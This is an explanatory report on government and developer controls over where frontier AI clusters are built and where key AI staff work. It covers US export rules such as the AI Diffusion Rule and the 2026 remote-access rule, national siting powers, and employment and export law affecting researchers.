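# Government and developer control over where frontier AI is trained and where its key staff work

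## What location controls are and what they are meant to achieve

Location controls are rules or orders that determine where artificial intelligence (AI) computing hardware is placed, or where particular people may live, travel or work. Governments issue most of them, but AI developers also issue some through employment contracts and internal security rules. The controls matter most for frontier models, the few most capable AI models at a given time, because training one takes hardware that only a handful of companies can afford and skills that few people have. Controlling where the hardware and people are gives a government or developer some influence over who builds the next frontier model and which country's laws apply.

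### The machines and the people

A frontier training cluster is a set of linked AI chips large enough to train one of the most capable models of its day. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, through an enormous series of calculations. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips do. Engineers pack the hardware tightly to keep the links short. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators cool the chips with liquid and release the heat through large cooling equipment outdoors.

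Because chip generations differ greatly in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents rather than chips. They divide a chip's peak operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by those of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, sets out this method, which Epoch AI also uses. The other common measure is IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing equipment needs, excluding cooling. At the end of November 2026, the largest site known to Epoch AI was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, with an estimated 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. State of AI's *Compute Index* puts the number of physical chips at 550,000, based on a post by Musk on 25 September. This number is smaller because each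 newer chip counts as more than one H100.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI counts buildings within roughly 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and several customers may share the chips. The total for Colossus 2 is therefore a ceiling on what one training run there could use. Grok 4, a 2025 model from the same company, used about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a legal threshold set at the size of today's largest site would be about a tenth of the record two years later.

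Safety-critical staff are the people whose skills determine whether developers train, secure and test a frontier model safely. They include alignment researchers, who study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend; security engineers, who keep intruders away from the weights; and evaluators, who test what a model can do and how it behaves. Nobody publishes a current count. According to rough tallies from 2025, organisations that openly work on AI safety employed about 600 people in technical jobs and 500 in policy and related work worldwide. Those tallies miss many academics and most security engineers, and include policy staff who fall outside the definition, so they give only an order of magnitude.

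### Five kinds of control

One kind of location control applies to hardware, and four apply to people. All the examples in the table are hypothetical, and Norland is a fictional country.

| Control | What it does | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Placement rule | Requires, forbids or caps computing capacity in a given territory | Norland forbids its companies to keep more than a tenth of their AI chips abroad |
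| Exit control | Makes a person ask permission to leave a country, or forbids the person to leave | Forty Norland model engineers must apply to a ministry two months before any foreign trip |
| Entry control | Limits which foreigners may come to work in a country | Norland grants 500 visas a year to foreign security engineers and turns the rest away |
| Assignment requirement | Puts a named person or class of staff in a particular post or place, by order or by contract | A developer's contract lets it send any alignment researcher to its Norland site at 60 days' notice |
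| Rotation scheme | Moves staff between posts or places after a fixed time | Norland's AI inspectorate moves each inspector to a different developer every 18 months |

One person may face several of these controls at once. For instance, China's travel controls on AI researchers are exit controls, and a researcher who gets permission to leave may still need a visa to enter another country.

### Ordering, forbidding and attaching conditions

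Suppose Norland's government wants the next large cluster built in its northern province. It can order a company to build there, or forbid building anywhere else in the country. It can also leave the choice open but offer things companies want, such as chips, building permits or grid connections, only to those that build in the north.

An order gives the most certain result where the state can enforce it, but it reaches only companies under the state's power, and somebody has to pay for a site the company would not have picked. A prohibition costs the state less but leaves the company more options, such as choosing a country the drafters did not think of, renting computing power from someone else, or dropping the project. Conditions work as long as the company wants what is on offer and cannot get it elsewhere. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since abandoned, set conditions of this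 kind. The White House offered trusted status to companies from close allies that met its security standards. This status allowed them to place up to 7% of their AI computing capacity in countries around the world.

The same three methods can control where people work. A ministry can post an official to a site, a state can forbid its engineers to take jobs abroad, and an employer can pay a bonus only to staff who stay at a given office. Conditions like the one on this bonus are the gentlest method. They are also the hardest to evaluate, because the people who accept the bonus are disproportionately those who already liked the office.

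### Where a cluster stands, who owns it and who uses it

A location rule determines where a cluster is, but not who owns the chips, who uses them or whom they serve. At a small data campus in Sines, Portugal, the Portuguese company Start Campus provides the site, Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*. There are about 12,600 chips, drawing 33 megawatts. Laxmidas (2026), in *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft*, reports that Nscale is British and that Microsoft uses the capacity to serve its own customers, who could be in any country where Microsoft sells. The largest sites also have users other than the owner. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of the Memphis chips alongside their owner. At Stargate UAE, a site under construction in the United Arab Emirates,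 Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as owner and OpenAI as user.

Remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network, is practical because distance adds little delay. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, by Epoch AI's calculation, while a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the January 2025 rule, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said that anyone with an account can use a chip remotely, whereas a missile is useful only to those who hold it. On the same programme, Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

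A state can base its legal authority on where something is, who owns it or how it is used. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, including a company that runs a data centre in another country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far the nationality principle reaches. They catalogued 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment value. Investment is a crude proxy for computing power, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024. The researchers also could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total investment,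 so the American share could be well above 48%. A government that gets a data centre built at home to gain independence may therefore find that the US government can still give orders to the company running it. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes how the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act addresses this problem with four "sovereignty tiers" that combine requirements for location and European ownership.

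### The five aims, and what would count as success

The aim that follows most directly from location controls is legal jurisdiction over the hardware. A government would achieve this if its regulator could demand usage records or order a halt to a training run, and the operator complied despite objections from a foreign owner or customer. Having the data centre on its soil is not enough. Richardson and colleagues also distinguish claiming jurisdiction from having control, which they say depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

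A government may instead want to deny capability to rivals. The controls succeed if the rival has less usable computing power, including rented and smuggled chips, than it would otherwise have had, and its models arrive later or perform worse as a result. A fall in recorded chip shipments is weaker evidence of this than it may seem, because it shows only that one channel has narrowed, and the rival may have started renting chips from a cloud provider.

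The secrets that location controls protect are mainly model weights, which let anyone who copies them run the model without paying to train it, and engineers' know-how. The location of a large cluster is hardly secret, because its cooling equipment shows up on satellite images and thousands of workers from many firms help to build it. According to Epoch AI, around 3,000 people were at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Guarding a site succeeds if the site has fewer thefts and leaks than similar unguarded sites. Protecting secrets is probably the hardest of the five aims to check, since an undetected theft leaves the same record as no theft. Staged break-ins by friendly testers can partly make up for the missing evidence.

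Some placement rules exist to give inspectors the access they need to machines, logs and staff. Satellites alone are not enough, because outsiders often do not know for certain who is using the chips inside a building. The rules would be working if inspectors got in when they asked and found breaches that someone had planted or already knew about. An inspection that finds nothing may mean either a clean site or a poor search. The same test applies to an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its models and staff.

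The remaining aim is to supply scarce skills where people need them, such as security engineers at a new cluster or evaluators in a government institute that cannot match company salaries. Counting filled posts is a misleading measure of success, because the newcomers must also be competent, stay long enough to do the work, and not leave a worse shortage behind them. In a field of perhaps a thousand people, moving twenty noticeably affects both the place they leave and the place they join.

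These aims can conflict. Admitting foreign inspectors to a guarded site increases the number of people who could leak its secrets, and an exit control that keeps know-how in the country may deter foreign engineers the same government hopes to attract.

### Displacement, and the limits of the evidence

Displacement happens when a restricted activity moves to another place or takes another form instead of stopping. Patel gave examples of both on the ChinaTalk programme. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it in his view for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and said that Chinese firms were also renting chips they could not buy. Displacement can also be very local. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for its Memphis site just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, Epoch AI suggests. How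 much displacement matters depends on the aim of the rule. A rule meant to keep hardware under a government's own law fails if the hardware goes abroad, but one meant to slow a rival down partly succeeds if it forces the rival to take a more expensive route.

Evidence on whether location controls work comes from several kinds of sources. Legal texts show what a government may demand, but not how often it does so. Construction records, satellite images and smuggling cases help to trace where clusters were built and where chips ended up. Engineers can test directly whether a chip's location is verifiable or whether one training run can span distant sites. For controls on people, the evidence includes case reports, mostly journalism about individual travel bans or transfers, which show that something happened but not how common it is. Surveys record intentions, which people do not always act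 on. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from natural experiments, which study a rule change or accident that affected some people or firms and not others. Much of that work concerns other skilled workers, so its findings apply only partly to AI staff. The history of weapons programmes is useful because the outcomes are known, although the technology was different.

Secrecy limits the evidence on where AI is trained and where key staff work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Richardson and colleagues warn that some governments deliberately under-report their computing projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. It infers which buildings are running from the colour smears that turning fans leave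 in satellite photographs, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Outsiders have no comparable way to observe controls on people, such as refused exit permits, because satellites cannot detect them.

The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Every site that has held Epoch AI's record for computing capacity since August 2024 is in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was partly meant to keep frontier training at home, can hardly be the reason, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes. More likely reasons are the supply of electricity and the fact that the companies are American. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres, the upper end of Epoch AI's forecast for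 the United States by late 2027, would take about 5% of American generating capacity but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. If the government had kept the rule, its defenders could have cited the same locations as proof that it worked. The rule might still have changed where the next-largest sites were built, but the locations of the record holders can't show whether it would have. The same problem arises with travel bans, because an engineer who stays home after one may never have meant to leave. To find out whether a ban made the difference, researchers would need to compare the engineers it covered with similar engineers it didn't, which is very hard when the government keeps its list of names secret.

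## Rules that decide where AI training clusters may be built

The United States has more influence than any other government over where AI clusters are built abroad, through its export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American export controls, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims control over foreign-made goods produced directly from American technology, software or factory equipment, including most advanced AI chips. A dealer who ships a thousand of these chips from Taiwan to Brazil may therefore need a BIS licence even if no American takes part in the sale.

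Export licensing lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuse chips to a site or set conditions for supplying them, but it cannot make anyone build a data centre. The most ambitious rule of this kind stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it.

### Country groups and company shares in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. The most generous exception went to 18 close allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. Companies from these countries could generally get chips without a licence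 after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against chip diversion and whose companies it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests.

The existing strict rules did not change for Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. All remaining countries formed a middle group, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and the Gulf states.

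For the middle group, BIS set limits in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

A buyer in the middle group could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, with little more than paperwork. Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country had used up its allocation for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse after that. The default allocation was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, half of what xAI used for Grok 4. A government could seek a larger allocation by giving the US government assurances, and a data centre operator could apply for "validated" status, which let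 it get much larger quantities if it took strict security measures.

The widest form of validated status was for companies from the United States and its close allies. Companies with this status did not need a separate licence for each site, but the status limited how they could spread their AI computing power across the world. An American company with one million H100-equivalents would have faced the following limits.

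| Where the capacity stands | Share of the company's total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the United States and the close allies | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company would have needed at least four host countries to use the whole 250,000, because three countries at the maximum of 70,000 each hold only 210,000. It could have put the other 250,000 in allied countries or kept them at home. A company with no interest in the middle group could have kept half of its chips in allied countries such as Japan and Norway.

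Because the limits were percentages of a company's total computing power, they rose as the company grew. A company with as much computing power as Colossus 2 now has, 1.475 million H100-equivalents, could have put about 103,000 of them in a single middle-group country, slightly more than it took to train Grok 4. The limits would therefore have allowed clusters of that size in India or the Gulf before long, but kept them small relative to the company's clusters elsewhere. For every 7 chips in one such country, the company would have needed at least 93 in other places, including at least 50 in the United States.

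A company below the 50% floor could comply by building more capacity in America or by building less abroad, so the rule did not require new construction in America. The company's choice would have depended on electricity, permits and customers, which the rule did not address.

### The government's reasoning and its critics

BIS believed that any export of the means to train advanced models raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a trusted company in an allied country. But it also thought that foreign companies needed large numbers of chips for the world to benefit from AI. And it accepted that American developers might have to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and to store models there to serve foreign customers well. It therefore allowed some clusters abroad, but aimed to put the largest ones in places with a low risk of diversion and to slow the spread of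 each new generation, so that the government had time to understand the dangers.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and BIS would normally refuse one for destinations outside the close allies. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt. People in other countries could still use the most advanced American models over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on applications or on the interfaces through which software calls a model. But a company in an allied country that used the licence exemption had to certify that it would not, without permission, rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the threshold.

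Critics thought the rule would drive customers away from American suppliers. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, argued in January 2025 that it would weaken American leadership in AI, because countries in the middle group would have a strong reason to look for other suppliers, and their money would help those suppliers catch up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, warned that governments the United States had ranked below its closest friends could gradually turn to Chinese technology.

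Whether the critics were right depends largely on how many good chips a country could have bought elsewhere. A buyer in Brazil or India might have reluctantly accepted the American conditions if Chinese factories could fill few foreign orders, but if they could fill many, the caps would have given China a market. BIS took that possibility seriously enough that, on the day it dropped the rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning makes Chinese chips less attractive only to buyers who fear American penalties.

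Nobody can test either side's prediction, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the Middle East and with new promises by American technology companies to build there. BIS planned to keep the licence requirement for most Gulf states but lift it for other countries, including India and Malaysia.

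In July 2026 the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Anyone who read the regulations without the press releases would have badly misunderstood how the law worked in practice. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in a document stating that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

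### From percentages to bargains with the Gulf

After May 2025 the Trump administration negotiated access to chips country by country. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed an AI cooperation framework that month. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers, and that the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

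The matching investment partly serves the purpose of the 50% floor. The floor would have limited American companies' capacity abroad in proportion to their capacity at home, whereas the bargain allows a cluster in Abu Dhabi in return for investment in the United States by the buyer's country. A draft rule of March 2026 would have applied the same idea more widely, by tying very large chip purchases to investment in American data centres. But a spending target may not produce a frontier training cluster, because an investor can meet it with many medium-sized sites, or with a share in a campus that an American company would have built anyway.

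On 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) improved the UAE's position again by moving it into an export-control group that BIS generally keeps for close partners. This made it easier to send military equipment, satellites and oil and gas technology there. The change was much narrower for AI chips, since sellers still needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient and all the users were on an approved list.

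The list covers UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names the eight as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Other companies can apply to join, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the application process undefined. BIS expected the whole reform to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year.

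Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, received approval for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply like any other company to stay on the list. A G42 cluster in Abu Dhabi would remain there under Emirati law, but its owner would be an American company, which the US government could regulate by nationality. The Diffusion Rule was meant to limit how much computing power each Gulf state could host, whereas the July rule allows clusters there and sets conditions on who owns them.

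### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

Under all these rules, companies from China and other restricted countries could still rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and also rescinded the Diffusion Rule. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule.

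Under the new control, a supplier must find out before shipping advanced chips to a data centre abroad whether the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in a restricted country or have an ultimate parent headquartered in one. If it does, the supplier needs a licence, even when the data centre is in Germany or Japan. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 restricted countries besides Macau, all under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

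The limit of 12 million TPP is low. It equals 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each, a figure that the technology news site TechCrunch also reported, or about 300 newer chips that each count as 2.5 H100s. Those 300 chips would fill a little more than four of Nvidia's standard 72-processor racks. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 750 H100s would need over five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. BIS is therefore restricting far more than the training of frontier models. A Chinese company that rents chips to adapt an existing model, or to serve one to many users, could easily need more than 750 H100s.

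Operators cannot get under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the count covers "linked data centers", which are separate sites networked to work as a single pool. If an operator in Norland rents 600 H100s at one site to a company from Beijing, the total is 9.6 million TPP and no licence is required. If the operator adds 200 more at a linked site 300 kilometres away, the total rises to 12.8 million TPP and a licence is required.

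It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Katten describes it as applying to a single company, whereas Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to companies in the plural. On the plural reading, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together put a data centre over the limit. An operator with many small Chinese customers would want to know which reading is correct before ordering more chips.

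The rule also applies to intermediaries. It covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a company inside those countries, takes part in such training or supplies the company with models. It also covers chips that a manufacturer abroad has already built into its own servers.

Suppliers are supposed to obtain information about the checks that a data centre runs on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption may matter more in practice than the limit itself, because BIS cannot monitor thousands of foreign data centres and so makes chip sellers responsible for finding out how they are used. The method depends on accurate customer records, so a shell company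 with a hidden Chinese owner could still get past an honest supplier.

Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. When a data centre begins to rent more than the limit to restricted customers, export law treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs permission. Data centres that were over the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Otherwise they face unspecified "future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. It has not said what it will weigh, or what happens to an operator whose application is still pending when the 90 days run out.

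The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for each user, if the supplier reports the customer and the amount of computing power to BIS. The exception does not cover any system that generates text, images or other content. It is also uncertain, because Katten found that the rule's introduction contradicts it by allowing operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days and then requiring a licence.

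An older control, which applies alongside the new one, requires a licence for chips supplied "for" a company from a restricted country. BIS now maintains that the older control has always covered data centres where such a company bought the chips or remotely uses more than half the computing power. Companies that read it more narrowly may already have broken it, and BIS has invited them to report themselves.

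The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no company from a restricted country will use them, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. For Malaysia, this reversed the May 2025 decision. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

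In these five countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, though their suppliers must report to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur while a Malaysian competitor nearby has to wait for a licence. As in the UAE, the rule favours American ownership more than any location. The limit on restricted customers still applies to American companies.

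That limit does not seem to apply to chips that never leave the United States, because the control covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Johor might therefore still be able to rent from a data centre in Texas, unless another law prohibits it. American authorities could at least inspect the machines in Texas and order the operator to cut the customer off.

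Law firms disagree about what the November rule changed for the UAE. Holland & Knight lists the country's licence requirement among the new ones. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) states that the rule kept the treatment from July, under which most shipments need a licence that BIS will normally grant. The July rule supports the second reading. In it, BIS wrote that it would "continue enforcing" the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, except for recipients on the approved list. The requirement therefore existed before November. It probably looks new because it had rested partly on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, so BIS had to give it a separate legal basis when it repealed the worldwide one.

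One of the two main American rules, the Diffusion Rule, set percentages that would have allowed more computing power abroad every year as companies grew. The other, the November limit, is a fixed number, so it will amount to fewer chips as each chip gets faster, unless BIS raises it. At 12 million TPP, it is already less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-group country receive each year without a licence.

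Direct chip sales to China have become slightly easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses to license them, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, allows case-by-case review for some less powerful chips. Once in China, the chips are subject to Chinese law, and American inspectors have no right to enter the sites that hold them.

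### Siting powers inside a country

At home, a government has stronger tools than export licences. It may own the land. It or a local authority also controls building permits and decides, directly or through a regulator, who gets connected to the grid. Democracies mostly use these powers to prohibit or encourage construction, much as they use the rules for sites abroad.

The American government uses federal land to attract developers. An executive order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directed the departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense to make suitable land available for large data centres, and promised faster permits. Qualifying projects include those that add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites the same month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky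 and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a nuclear past, and their fences and guards could suit a cluster that holds secrets. But developers can choose to build elsewhere, so if private land in Texas offers a quicker power connection, the government can only improve its terms or give up.

Grid connection rules give officials more control, because a cluster can't run without electricity. A 2025 Texas law set conditions for connecting customers of 75 megawatts or more, including equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. Ireland's energy regulator went further in 2021, when it told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data centre was in a region short of power, which nearly halted new connections around Dublin. Such decisions can push a cluster out of a region within months, but the authority that makes them usually has no say in where it goes next.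 A developer that can't get power in Dublin may build in the west of Ireland or in another country.

Planning law can also rule out locations. In 2022 the Dutch government began to bar new data centres of more than ten hectares and 70 megawatts from nearly the whole country, leaving two areas in the north where they could still be built. This is about as close as a prohibition comes to choosing the site, but a company that likes neither area can build in Germany, and the Dutch government then loses both the data centre and its territorial jurisdiction over it.

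China has gone furthest in choosing regions. The central government named eight national computing hubs under a programme called East Data, West Compute, which began in 2022. Four are in the west and north, in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. The Huawei site at Horinger, whose computing power Epoch AI estimated from satellite images, is in the Inner Mongolian hub. In December 2023 the government set a target of placing at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity in the hubs by the end of 2025.

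For private Chinese companies, the programme mainly combines cheap power in favoured places with harder approvals elsewhere. But the government appoints the leaders of the state-owned telecommunications companies and can tell them where to build. Of all the powers described here, this one is the closest to a direct order on where to build. However, the 60% target counts all computing capacity, so a hub could help meet it with ordinary cloud servers and no training clusters.

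## What governments and employers can legally require of staff

Governments and employers have less legal power over people than over hardware, largely because people can resign. The powers they do have are mostly powers to forbid. An employer can sometimes delay a researcher's move to a competitor by a few months. A state can forbid her to do certain work, enter the country or, in some places, leave it. In peacetime, very few legal systems let anyone order a civilian to do a particular job in a particular place.

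### Employment contracts and security clearances

In nearly all American states, either side can end a job at any time unless the contract provides otherwise. A developer in San Francisco can therefore dismiss a security engineer who refuses to move to a cluster in Texas, but it can't force her to go. British contracts often include a mobility clause, which lets the employer move staff to another site, but tribunals limit how employers use it. In *United Bank v Akhtar* (1989), a bank told a junior employee in Leeds to move to Birmingham within a week and offered no help with the cost. The appeal tribunal found that the bank had broken the contract despite the mobility clause, because it had to give him reasonable notice. A 1992 statute also forbids British courts to order an employee to do any work, or to attend any place to do it. Dismissal is therefore the employer's only real threat, and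 it is a weak one against an alignment researcher who has other offers.

A non-compete clause bars employees from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, treats almost all such clauses in employment contracts as void, and since 2024 it has done so even when the contract was signed in another state. British courts enforce non-competes that protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and are no wider than reasonably necessary. British employers can also impose long notice periods and put staff on garden leave, when they stay on full pay and do no work but may not start another job.

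Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, held some staff to non-compete terms of up to a year. A Google researcher in California could have joined OpenAI immediately after resigning, because the state doesn't enforce non-competes, although trade-secret law would still have forbidden her to take files with her. A developer that wants to keep its researchers therefore has stronger legal tools in London than in San Francisco. These tools restrict whom researchers can work for after they leave, but not where they can live.

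Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, argues in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that democracies should not copy Chinese travel bans. He suggests that publicly funded training for strategic talent could instead come with cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or reports on later jobs. Private employers in California have little room for repayment clauses, because since January 2026 the state has banned most new contract terms that make workers pay when they leave. Employers can still reclaim some signing bonuses.

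Security clearances give a government more influence over staff, because it can attach conditions to their access to secret information. The US Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. Americans who hold one must report private foreign travel in advance, and the government can withdraw the clearance if they don't. They may then lose their job, but they keep their passport. If frontier developers had to give sensitive posts only to cleared staff, the government would gain some control over those people's travel without passing an exit law. A major drawback is that this would exclude the many AI researchers in the United States who are foreign, since the government normally gives clearances only to citizens.

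### Rules on what staff may do

Export law lets the American government control some work done inside the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A company can release technology by letting someone read source code, study a machine closely enough to learn how it works, or listen to a technical briefing.

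The US Bureau of Industry and Security uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence to decide which country's licensing rules apply. If a Texas company wants to show controlled plans for chip-making equipment to a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it needs the same licence it would need to send the plans to China. If she has since become a Canadian citizen, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the plans to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreigners under the rule.

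Published information and research meant for open publication are exempt, which covers much academic AI work. BIS also left deemed exports out of the licence requirements for advanced AI chips when it revised them in October 2023. Those requirements therefore don't stop a Chinese citizen from working on such chips in an American office, though older controls on chip technology still may. A company that can't get a licence for an employee can give them other work. American export rules generally apply to dealings between people only when they transfer technology, and do not restrict people's movement as such (National Law Review, 2026).

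China's Export Control Law (*中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020), passed by the NPC Standing Committee, covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items, including technical data, to foreigners. A Chinese engineer could therefore break it by explaining a controlled design to a foreign colleague without leaving Beijing.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before they knowingly ship, service or otherwise support items for making advanced chips at a factory in China. The requirement covered work done abroad, even with goods outside American export rules. "US persons" are citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone inside the United States. The rule applied to factories making processors at roughly 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips above set density levels.

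Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers began withdrawing engineers from Yangtze Memory, a chip maker in Wuhan. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, which suggests how many senior careers the rule could disrupt. None of these reports establishes how many people left for good.

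A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American at ASML can therefore do work that an American at Yangtze Memory can't do without a licence. An American engineer at Yangtze Memory can still stay in Wuhan, either by moving to a factory that makes older chips or by giving up American citizenship and keeping the same job.

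### The right to leave, and the power to refuse entry

States have wide freedom to keep foreigners out. American law lets the President suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival he considers harmful to the country's interests. President Trump used this power in May 2020 against Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's "military-civil fusion" programme.

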